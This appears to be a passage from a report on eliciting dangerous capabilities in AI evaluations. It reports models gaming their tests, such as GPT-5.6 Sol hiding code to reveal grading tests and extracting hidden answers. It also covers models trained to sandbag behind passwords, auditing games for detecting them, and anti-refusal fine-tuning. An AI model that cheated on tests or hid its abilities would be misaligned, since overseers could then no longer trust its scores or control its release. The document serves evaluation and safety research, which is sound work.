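The percentages are a rule of thumb, as the guide says in a footnote, and the number of tasks in the tuning set matters more. UK AISI's 71 hacking tasks might divide into 3, 50 and 18. This split protects against a score that is too high, but it weakens a null result. Suppose the model can reliably solve a tenth of all tasks of this kind. The chance that 18 held-back tasks include none of these is about 15%, against less than 0.1% for all 71. If the model solves none of the held-back tasks, the evaluator should therefore also report any successes on the tuning tasks. If the prompt contained no hints about the solutions, those successes are evidence that the model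 has the ability.

### Sorting the failures

Evaluators get the reasons they record in a tuning log from reading failed runs. METR calls a failure spurious if it has a simple fix and real if it has no obvious fix, and this distinction determines what the evaluator does next. An intermediate category, "tradeoffs", covers failures that are easy to fix on one task but whose fix may cause problems on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to check less would cause careless errors on other tasks.

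The evaluator must fix every spurious failure, even one that first appears in the final test, by repairing the problem and rerunning the task, continuing the run from that point, or counting the run as a success. For real failures, the evaluator tries in good faith to improve performance on the tuning tasks, then lets any remaining failures stand. Failures that involve tradeoffs can be treated as either spurious or real. Tuning can stop once no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has either dealt with every major type of failure or dealt with the five most important and seen new types appear.

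According to METR, a spurious failure in the model's behaviour should be visible to an attentive person without expertise in the subject, and it should recur in the same direction, as when a model keeps assuming that tasks are easier than they are. METR's comparison of coding tools also found a spurious failure in the test itself. The researcher looked for tasks on which Codex or Claude Code did much worse than METR's own scaffolds and read those transcripts. In some of them, the scoring software had rejected correct answers because they contained a space or a line break, which the scores alone would not have revealed.

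This work takes much of the time in a test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its current routine of choosing and adjusting a scaffold on a small set of tasks, then running each task in a larger set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but breakdowns, repairs and checks usually extend the process to at least one or two weeks. An evaluator with three days of access would have to skip most of this process.

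A failure analysis is hard to fake if others can check it against the transcripts. METR's 2024 procedure requires a summary of what went wrong in every failed run. If the summary for a run is that the model lost a password after turn 140, a third party with the transcript can check this in minutes. Checking a small sample can be enough. If 30% of the explanations were made up, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them 97% of the time.

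An evaluator can now have a language model summarise every failed run overnight, and the summaries may be mostly accurate. This is useful, but accurate summaries no longer show that a skilled person thought about the failures. It is harder to fake the next stage, in which the evaluator names a cause, fixes it and shows that the tested model then solves the task. Only a correct diagnosis reliably produces that result, and anyone with the scaffold and access to the model can repeat it.

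Sorting failures also requires judgement. METR warned that its procedure is labour-intensive and that misclassified failures can push the estimate up or down. Labelling a fixable bug as a real failure makes the model look weaker than it is, so an evaluator who wants a low score has a reason to do it. METR's criterion for adequate elicitation, that another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the score, offers some protection. An outsider with the transcripts can look for a recurring failure that the evaluator called real but that such a team could probably fix in a day.

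### When the model cheats

Reading transcripts can also reveal that a score is too high. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

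How the evaluator counts runs in which the model cheats can change the result drastically. If ten runs include two honest successes, three honest failures and five cheats, the success rate is 20% when the cheats count as failures, 70% when they count as successes, and 40% when the evaluator discards them. METR faced this choice when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon for a 50% success rate.

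| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range that METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

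GPT-5.4 had shown the same problem on a smaller scale. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's first estimate was roughly 13 hours, which fell to about 6 once reviewers disallowed the successes that came from cheating. An evaluator who published the first figure without reading the runs would have roughly doubled the model's apparent ability.

Counting cheating runs as failures makes sense when measuring how well a model does honest work, but it is a less cautious choice for a null result. A model that cheated might still have been able to solve the task without cheating. In a hacking test, a model that breaks into the grading software may even have demonstrated the skill being tested. An evaluator who wants a low score could also be quick to call an unusual solution cheating. METR's 2024 guidelines treat a score that falls after researchers remove or rerun failed runs as evidence of gaming,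 and a score that falls because runs were labelled as cheating should raise the same suspicion. Publishing the result under each way of counting these runs, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, lets readers see how much the choice matters.

METR currently uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and people flag others by hand. Several reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide the scores. The results can also lead METR to change its tests, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes altering or removing tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats. If a tuning log records scores but not cheating, a gain that came from teaching the model to look for shortcuts might therefore be mistaken for a real improvement.

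### Names, logs and a common floor

The name of a scaffold is weak evidence of effort. Anyone can download a well-known one in minutes, and its name doesn't show how well the evaluator set it up. METR, for example, had to add automatic retries and messages about the remaining tokens to its versions of Codex and Claude Code. Suppose 95% of diligent evaluators and 85% of careless ones can name a reputable scaffold. In the earlier example, where a null result left a 9.1% chance that the model had the ability, naming one would lower that chance only to 8.7%.

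A tuning log with reasons, results and discarded settings should do better. If 80% of diligent evaluators and 20% of careless ones can show a log that agrees with the runs, the chance falls to 5.2%. These proportions are guesses, and they would change if regulators began to reward long logs. A program that rewords the prompt and records every score can produce 500 entries in a night. Each entry would be true, but few would give a reason that refers to an observed failure. A reader should look at what the changes responded to and whether the later ones still helped, and ignore the log's length.

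Bad scaffolds do the most damage, so one remedy is to set a minimum standard. OpenAI asks outside evaluators who test its models' capabilities to use Codex as a "common floor", so that they run at least a baseline through the interface real users are likely to have, not only through a stripped-down one. OpenAI has also begun giving evaluators specific guidance on getting the most out of its models, such as the guide to setting up Codex that it gave METR for testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

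One advantage of the proposal is that Codex is open source, so another team with the same access to the model can repeat the baseline. Under the proposal, a null result from a home-made loop that cannot handle long records would no longer be enough. A developer that wanted its models to look harmless would also have little reason to urge its evaluators to use stronger tools.

But OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because it makes both Codex and the models under test. A standard based on Codex would promote its product and let it define the minimum effort for testing its own models. The conflict of interest would be greater in comparisons between companies, where OpenAI suggests Codex as one possible shared scaffold. Since OpenAI has optimised Codex for its own models, rival models might do worse in it than they would elsewhere, and a danger test would then make them look safer than they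 are.

METR's results are a more direct objection, since Codex probably did no better than Triframe with GPT-5, and may have done worse. A floor below the best available scaffold is still useful, but only if evaluators keep working after they reach it. OpenAI itself says that a claim about a model's full ability requires the strongest credible set-up, and that a standard scaffold can understate ability. The danger is that evaluators, particularly those with a short testing window, will run the model in Codex and stop there. Requiring them to report the Codex baseline next to the result from their own best scaffold would make this visible. If their own scaffold scores higher, the difference shows what their work added.

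### Skill that leaves little trace

The strongest objection to judging evaluators by tuning logs is that good elicitation depends on skill that logs do not capture. UK AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. An experienced engineer might double the score by reading three transcripts and changing one sentence in the prompt, while a mediocre team might make 60 careful changes without improving it and produce a longer log. Rewarding longer logs would push evaluators towards paperwork.

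UK AISI has responded by putting the routine parts of elicitation into a checklist, which covers establishing a baseline, running a pilot study, finding and fixing glaring failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly and exhausting the known prompting techniques. Its researchers report both negative and positive results in a common format so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. The institute leaves the more intuitive parts as norms that staff revise as they learn. A checklist can't supply exceptional skill, but it does catch omissions, and the 2024 cases suggest that omissions can be the bigger problem.

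The engineer's skill also leaves more evidence than the objection implies. The origin of the idea may remain unclear, but the log records one change, the reason for it and a doubled score. Outsiders can repeat the experiment without understanding the engineer's intuition, and the short log would be more impressive than a long one.

This reply works only when something raised the score. Suppose two teams test a model on a dangerous task and every change leaves the score at zero. One team may have tried everything a talented attacker would think of and the other only what was on the checklist, but their logged scores would be identical. An expert could get some idea of which team was better from the reasons for each change, but that is a judgement about quality, and two experts could disagree. For such a null result, the retest by a second team that METR suggested would be more reliable than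 the log, as long as it happens before the release decision.

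## Fine-tuning and access to models without refusals

Better prompts and scaffolds leave the model unchanged, but an evaluator can also train it further. Reports often fail to distinguish two kinds of further training, which support different claims. Anti-refusal training teaches the model to stop refusing harmful requests, producing a helpful-only model that attempts whatever the user asks. Task fine-tuning trains the model on the dangerous task, or on closely related material, to make it better at that task.

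### Removing a mask or adding an ability

A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can design genetic sequences that get past DNA sellers' screening tools. The version OpenAI planned to release refused the task. SecureBio also tested a "railfree" version, which had no learned refusals or outside filters. That version scored higher than any model the group had tested before, though its method would be inconvenient in practice.

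When a helpful-only model fails a test, the failure is better evidence of limited capability than a refusal is. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 fell well short of the ability needed to run an online influence operation on its own, while the fully trained model kept refusing. In September, Anthropic reported that a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but cautioned that the test appeared saturated. If evaluators had tested only versions that refuse, the two models would have looked the same.

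When a score rises after task fine-tuning, it is harder to tell whether the model already had the ability or the training added it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. Telling a model to act as a professional translator is a reasonable way to test its French, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not. Fine-tuning can likewise bring out an ability or supply it.

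Further training can raise a model's performance across a whole field. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 further to make GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model, and reports that it outperforms GPT-5.5 at beneficial biology, often with fewer tokens. A null result for a general model therefore doesn't necessarily apply to a version trained further in the relevant field.

| Version tested | What a null result supports | What it leaves open |
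|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | People who simply asked got no help | Whether the model has the ability |
| Helpful-only | The model failed even though it did not refuse | Whether it was sandbagging or poorly elicited, and whether training would add the ability |
| Fine-tuned on the task | The model still failed after this amount of training on these data | Whether more or better training would succeed |

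How much fine-tuning and access an evaluator needs depends on who can train the model. A null result from a helpful-only version may be enough if customers can use the model only through the developer's servers and cannot fine-tune it, but not if its weights are public.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

Researchers who want to know how well fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities need models whose abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues built them in four steps:

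1. They took a strong model and a weak one. For programming, these were a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and a Pythia model with 1 billion.
2. They trained the strong model to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt, and to imitate the weak model's answers otherwise.
3. They measured the score with and without the password. The gap between the two is the hidden ability.
4. They trained the locked model further without using the password, and measured how much of the gap closed.

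A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability in programming, mathematics and finding mistakes in code, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked others, even if they had different passwords, but training on a subject that the lock had never covered wasn't very effective.

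The quality of the demonstrations limited the result more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than its teacher but often far below its own hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 test of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model to elicit hacking abilities and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons abilities. Evaluators testing whether a model exceeds human experts have the same problem, since nobody can supply demonstrations at that level.

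An evaluator who cannot produce good answers may still be able to recognise them, and can then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for its own successes. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the model write 640 answers per round, trained it on the best 64 and repeated this for 50 rounds, or 32,000 answers in all. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability but worked much worse on mathematics, because the locked model imitated such a poor mathematician that it produced few correct answers to reward. If a model almost never succeeds at the start, its failure after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

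Most of the limits of these experiments make fine-tuning look more effective than it is. A simple password rule is probably easier to undo than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model. In a toy experiment, very small models that were locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later. The experiments also measure only how well fine-tuning reveals an ability that some prompt could have brought out, not how much ability it could add.

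### Fine-tuning against the alternatives

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which changes a running model's internal activity without changing its weights. It tested password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, which are also trained to divert their internal activity when the password is missing. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the hidden abilities but steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning as the method of choice.

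Le and colleagues dispute part of that verdict. Let h be the list of numbers that describes the model's internal state at one layer, and v the direction in which this state differs between honest and underperforming answers. Ordinary steering adds a push along v. Their method removes the current value along v and writes in the value t that the model has when it answers honestly:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + tv.

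A model with 1.5 billion parameters shows most clearly why this matters. Its value along v was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked, and accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 60% of the way from locked to unlocked. Setting the value to zero, about 30% of the way, closed only 26% of the accuracy gap.

Across eleven password-locked models, the new method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, about the same as fine-tuning. It recovered 99% and 94% on two of the models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, but only 44% on a third, and it failed on circuit-broken models. It also needs examples of the model answering honestly. Le and colleagues got these for the password-locked models by using the password, which an evaluator with an unfamiliar model would not have. They suggest that a few honest examples could be used instead, but the direction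 v depended on what caused the underperformance, so a direction found for one cause may not work for another.

Fine-tuning is still more dependable for evaluators who are allowed to do it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls it the most widely used method for recovering hidden abilities.

### Why a helpful-only model is not enough

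In an experiment by UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team trained models, some of which secretly underperformed on certain tests, and another team tried to identify those models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that many rounds of training on a single correct demonstration of the task brought out the full performance of every underperforming model.

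Anti-refusal training cut refusals almost to zero, but scores on most tests got worse. Earlier studies had succeeded with this training, and Taylor and colleagues think this is because those studies often used training data much closer to the tests. An evaluator who relies only on a helpful-only model can thus miss an ability that the model hides by answering badly.

Training on a different task can also fail. One model, Oak, underperformed only on InterCode-CTF, the flag-finding puzzles that Palisade also used. Training it on other tasks barely improved its score on the puzzles. Training it on a single puzzle solution raised that score by about 35 percentage points, but the testing team only learned this afterwards. The team had 80 person-hours for this phase and ran out of time to set up training for tasks that use tools. It therefore classified Oak as harmless, and could truthfully have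 reported that it had fine-tuned the model.

Giving Oak its password raised its score by only 13 points, so the 35-point gain from training probably included some new ability. Training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't hiding any ability too, by 10 points in two cases. On noughts and crosses, most models approached 100% after training, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in its demonstration. A higher score after fine-tuning therefore does not prove that a model was hiding ability.

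Taylor and colleagues warn that models that underperform for reasons of their own may be harder to unlock than these. Such a model could do well on training tasks and still underperform elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, it could also avoid ever producing the successful answers that training would reinforce.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published a much larger example in August 2025, when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. Since anyone could then modify them, OpenAI argues in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment should cover fine-tuning by a malicious party. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI tested this on gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

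The team simulated an attacker who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. The team used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods, which are better than the tools most real attackers would have.

The paper reports results for both parts of the training. Anti-refusal training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests and brought refusals close to 0% while keeping its general abilities. The team then tried to maximise the model's ability in biology and hacking. For biology, it trained the model to use a web browser and combined public and internal question sets with a new synthetic set. The synthetic questions covered finding errors in laboratory protocols, where the model was weakest compared with experts. For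 hacking, the team used 264 flag-finding puzzles and reserved the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of training | Large gains on many tests | Slight gain on professional puzzles, within the margin of error |
| Main source of the gain | Fewer refusals and the browser | Neither helped much, since the model had never refused these tasks and seldom used the browser |
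| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one of four main tests, worse on the others | Below o3 on the professional puzzles |
| Remaining weakness | Below human experts at finding errors in protocols | No success on simulated networks without hints |

One biology test, a set of written questions about creating biological threats, shows how much the refusals mattered. The released model scored zero because it refused, while human experts scored about 20%. After training, the model scored above the experts. The first and last scores alone don't show whether OpenAI taught the model something or only stopped it from refusing, so separate results for anti-refusal training are useful.

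The team also tried other ways to raise the hacking score, such as supervised training on successful solutions and letting the model choose among several proposed actions. None added more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" threshold in either field, and the findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

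This is strong evidence about attackers like the simulated one, but Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why the results might still be too low. Their data were fairly small and lacked, for example, real, previously unknown software flaws, and their scaffolds were basic. OpenAI had also filtered some dangerous biology out of the model's original training data, and an attacker might add it back. The team found little sign that the filtering had weakened the model, since a similar model trained without the filtering did about equally well in biology, but that comparison is indirect.

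METR (2025) reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. It asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability, and to train on data that more closely resembled the protocol-error test. OpenAI published results for the version that had only anti-refusal training and added the synthetic set on protocol errors. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counts eight in its table and describes another as partly addressed. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI approved the text, and the review covered only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days. OpenAI told METR that it had preregistered thresholds for "High" in biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them.

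### What a record of fine-tuning should state

The sentence "we fine-tuned the model and it stayed below the threshold" is cheap to produce. A careless team could ask an older model for 200 answers to questions it can't answer well, train on them for an hour and find no improvement. Its report would be true, and the result would say almost nothing about the model. A useful record would state:

- How many examples the team used, who or what produced them, and how accurate they were. A plateau slightly above the accuracy of the examples suggests that the data set the limit.
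- How many training steps the team ran, and how many times the model saw each example.
- How much computing the team used. Wallace and colleagues' seven-figure sum describes their simulated attacker and isn't an itemised account of their own spending.
- The learning curve, which plots the model's score against training steps, on tasks that were not in the training data.
- How much the same training method improved the model on a harmless related task, such as ordinary laboratory planning.

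The last two items together show whether the training did anything. The following scores are invented:

| Team | Dangerous task after 0, 100, 200 and 400 steps | Harmless task after the same steps | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12%, 12%, 11%, 12% | 30%, 30%, 31%, 30% | The training did not work |
| B | 12%, 17%, 22%, 27% | 30%, 41%, 50%, 56% | The team stopped too early |
| C | 12%, 13%, 14%, 14% | 30%, 45%, 55%, 56% | The method works, but found little to bring out with these data |

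All three teams could say that they fine-tuned the model, and if the threshold were 30%, all three would report a null result. Only Team C's result would provide much evidence that the model lacks the capability, but its flat curve could still come from poor examples of the dangerous task, as happened with the demonstrations from Llama 7B. Team C could check this by training again on better examples and seeing whether the curve levels off at a higher score.

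Oak's results show that a harmless task cannot replace the dangerous one. A harmless task tests whether the training method works, but a model that hides only the dangerous ability may improve on every harmless task without revealing that ability.

Suppose 60% of diligent evaluators and 40% of careless ones can say that they fine-tuned the model. That statement would lower the chance that the model has the ability, after the null result in the earlier example, from 9.1% to 7.8%. If 50% of diligent evaluators and 5% of careless ones could show all five items, the chance would fall to 3.7%. These percentages are guesses, but the full record is much harder for a careless evaluator to produce than the statement, because producing it honestly requires a working training method. Good fine-tuning also makes the test itself less likely to miss the ability, so the record is evidence about the test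 as well as the evaluator's diligence.

The cheapest remaining way to cheat is to do the harmless training well but spend little on the dangerous data. Good data are expensive because experts have to make or select them. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. An outside expert could judge a sample, but publishing dangerous examples would help attackers. METR's review shows a way around this, since OpenAI gave the reviewers a confidential description of the data, along with transcripts from tests of an earlier fine-tuned model.

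One good demonstration can be enough to uncover an ability the model already has, so fine-tuning does not always need a large computing budget. But supporting the claim that a well-funded attacker could not add an ability takes a budget comparable with the attacker's.

### Who has reported fine-tuning

Developers report testing helpful-only models more often than they report task fine-tuning. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* found that two of seven developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had reported testing helpful-only models, and that none had reported fine-tuning on a dangerous task or field. OpenAI published its gpt-oss study a month later.

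By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute was reviewing eight developers. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI said it used custom versions "where relevant", but its document on GPT-5 did not specify which tests used them. Google DeepMind described scaffolds, tools and repeated attempts but was not credited with helpful-only training or task fine-tuning, and the other five mentioned no elicitation methods. Three of those five, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had published their models' weights, so outsiders could fine-tune them. The 2026 reports on Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol describe helpful-only versions but leave open whether the models were also fine-tuned for the test tasks.

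If a report doesn't mention this work, the developer may still have done it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several developers' reports and found that all were weak at listing elicitation conditions in detail. The omission still counts somewhat against the developer, which could have mentioned the work.

If an outside evaluator's report doesn't mention fine-tuning, the developer may be the reason. The evaluator can't fine-tune a closed model unless the developer provides the means, which Charnock and colleagues include only in the second and third of their three access levels. They based the levels on public information and warn that these may not match the access companies give. An evaluator that asked for fine-tuning access and didn't get it should say so in its report, so that readers can attribute the gap to the developer.

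## Testing the evaluator with capabilities known to be present

Chemists who test a sample for a poison often run the same test on a second sample, called a positive control, to which they have added the poison themselves. If the test misses the poison there, a negative result on the first sample doesn't show that the poison is absent. An outsider could check an evaluator in the same way, using a model with a planted capability, which is one that someone has deliberately built in and hidden. The outsider would give the evaluator the model without mentioning the capability and record whether the evaluator finds it.

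Token counts, run counts and fine-tuning logs record what an evaluator put into a test. A detection rate, the share of planted capabilities that the evaluator finds, measures the combined result of effort and skill. It also comes closest to directly measuring q₁ in Kaur's formula, the chance of finding an ability where it exists.

In the earlier example, a diligent evaluator finds an ability 90% of the time and a careless one 30%. If those rates hold for planted capabilities, a diligent evaluator is three times as likely to find one, and a careless evaluator is seven times as likely to miss it. Spending money is not enough to find a planted capability, and a careless evaluator can fake finding it only by learning what it is in advance, so whoever plants it has to keep it secret.

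### Planted errors in software

The computer scientist Harlan Mills applied this idea to programs. He proposed inserting known errors at random, testing the program, and using the share of planted errors found to estimate how many original errors remain. If testers find s of S planted errors and n original ones, the estimated number of original errors is

N = n × S / s.

Simon Fraser University's course page *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives an example in which testers find 73 of 100 planted errors and 219 original ones. This implies that the program had about 300 original errors, of which about 81 remain. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to put correct confidence limits on such estimates.

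The formula is uninformative for a null result. If the evaluator found no real dangerous capabilities, n is zero, so the estimate is zero whether the evaluator found 19 of 20 planted capabilities or only one. The useful figure here is the detection rate, s/S.

Mills's method assumes that planted errors are about as hard to find as original ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises an experiment on 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. Researchers made 408 versions with one planted error each, and judged how hard an error was to find by how long the version ran before it failed. Both planted and original errors could be extremely hard to find, which supports the assumption. But errors of the same type varied widely in difficulty, and a planted error occasionally corrected an original one.

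### Fictitious weapons in X-ray images

Airports use planted threats on a much larger scale. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales say the principle is older than airport screening, citing a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspection. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce software that would show screeners fictional images of guns and other threats and record their responses. Officials hoped it would also make screeners more diligent.

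Such systems now add a fictitious threat to between 1% and 4% of bags. When a screener reports something suspicious, the software immediately shows whether the threat was fictitious. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who find too few of these threats.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. In an average half-year, a reliability of 0.7, enough for rough comparisons, required 125 images per screener, while 0.8 required 214 and 0.9 required 481.

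The number needed for 0.7 also doubled over the four years, from 93 to 189, as hit rates rose and the screeners' scores bunched near the top. The screeners may have improved, or may have learned to recognise the images.

Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on fictitious threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of catching the real item. On average, screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the fictitious ones. Hit rates on fictitious threats therefore helped identify the better screeners but overstated how many real threats a screener would catch.

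### What 20 planted capabilities can show

Suppose an evaluator finds 12 of 20 planted capabilities. Its estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. If a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability before testing, a null result from this evaluator lowers that chance to 9.1% if the detection rate is 60%, 13.8% if it is 36%, and 4.5% if it is 81%. If releasing a dangerous model is 12 times worse than needlessly delaying a safe one, Kaur's rule allows release only when the chance is below 7.7%. That threshold lies between 4.5% and 13.8%, so finding 12 of 20 planted capabilities is not enough to settle the decision.

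A sample of 20 planted capabilities can still separate very good evaluators from very bad ones. An evaluator with a true detection rate of 90% would find at least 13 of the 20 almost every time, while one with a true rate of 30% would do so about 0.1% of the time. Smaller differences are much harder to detect. An evaluator with a true rate of 60% would find at least as many as one with a rate of 75% in about one comparison in five, and telling those two apart reliably would take around 150 planted capabilities each.

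An evaluator who found all 20 planted capabilities could still have a miss rate of up to 14%. If a wrong release is 100 times worse than a needless delay, a null result justifies release in this example only if the miss rate is at most 4%. To show a miss rate that low, an evaluator would have to find 74 planted capabilities without a miss.

These calculations treat each planted capability as an independent test. If all 20 were hidden the same way, a single technique might uncover them all, and the effective sample size would be closer to 1 than to 20.

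An evaluator could also reach a 100% detection rate by calling every model dangerous. The test set therefore has to include models with no hidden capabilities, so that false alarms can be counted. These models matter much more when the evaluator can just report a suspicion than when a detection counts only if the evaluator gets the model to do the task.

### The sandbagging games

The experiment by UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic that showed how well a single demonstration brings out hidden performance was a game designed with false alarms in mind. Taylor and colleagues describe a red team that prepared the five models and a blue team that tested them. Each team had three or four people, and a referee enforced the rules.

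The red team built two password-locked models, Cedar and Oak. A locked model qualified only if its password raised its score on some task by at least 10 percentage points. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tasks. Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and its "password" was a formatting change. It did well when its tool description was indented by two spaces and badly with the usual four. The other three models had no hidden capabilities, though the red team gave two of them odd behaviors to arouse suspicion.

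The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, and then another 80 in which it could also train them. To win, it had to put the probability of underperformance at 90% or more for both locked models and at 50% or less for the others. This table shows its overall estimates:

| Model | What the red team built | Estimate before training was allowed | Final estimate |
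|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Hides nothing; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Hides nothing; sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Hides nothing; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team classified only Oak correctly at first, and two models correctly at the end. Its first report recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The team was also more confident that Oak was underperforming on reasoning questions than on the hacking puzzles, although Oak was underperforming only on the puzzles. Its final estimate was 49% for both Oak and Maple, even though Maple hid nothing. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated some estimates to meet the rules for winning.

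Transcripts misled the team because Cedar made the same kinds of mistakes as a weaker model, while harmless models behaved strangely. An automated reader found Baobab's accuracy of almost exactly 50% on one test suspicious in itself. Yew was a copy of a comparison model that the team knew was harmless, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected Yew to be more capable and mistook its ordinary weaknesses for concealment.

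Prompting was no better. The team tried 16 prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and harmless models often improved as much as the locked ones. Probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, gave the right signal on Cedar. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and failed on Oak, so the team didn't rely on them.

Training revealed that Cedar was sandbagging and helped to show that Maple was not. It also raised Baobab's score on science questions, which sustained the team's mistaken suspicion that Baobab was sandbagging. The team had no time to train Yew, and later analysis suggested that training would probably have cleared it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that training on examples of the task may be infeasible for open-ended work, where perfect answers are hard to demonstrate.

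Asking a model directly can produce false alarms too. For *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked several models, including Cedar and Oak, 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B, the ordinary model the red team had used to build both, gave three false confessions. One was that it had been taught to imitate a weaker model, which was true of Cedar but not of Llama.

In an easier trial game, the same blue team had 40 person-hours and caught one of two locked models, with no false alarms. The red team had made only a token effort to fool the blue team, so the planted models account for much of the difference between the two games. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team across both games are too few to estimate detection rates.

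### Whether planted abilities resemble natural ones

A planted ability may be much easier to bring out than a natural one. An evaluator who knows that a little training undoes most password locks could find 20 out of 20 planted abilities and still miss an ability that arose in ordinary training and needs an unusual scaffold.

Planted abilities can also be unrealistically hard to detect. Taylor and Bloom note in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that the red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, so the models did not have to reason about when to underperform. A model that chose to hide an ability might give itself away in its written reasoning. Software researchers have also found that hand-planted errors seem harder to detect than real ones.

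Both problems limit what a score on a control means, but neither makes the control useless. An evaluator who misses an easy planted ability would probably miss harder natural ones, so failing a control is informative even if passing it is not. The airport results suggest that imperfect imitations can still rank evaluators, but that an evaluator who finds 60% of planted abilities may not find 60% of natural ones.

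Taylor and Bloom also note that password-locking has the same structure as ordinary under-elicitation, because in both cases the model would do better under some other condition, such as a different prompt. They count this as a flaw in a game about catching deliberate underperformance, but it is an advantage in a test of how well an evaluator elicits abilities.

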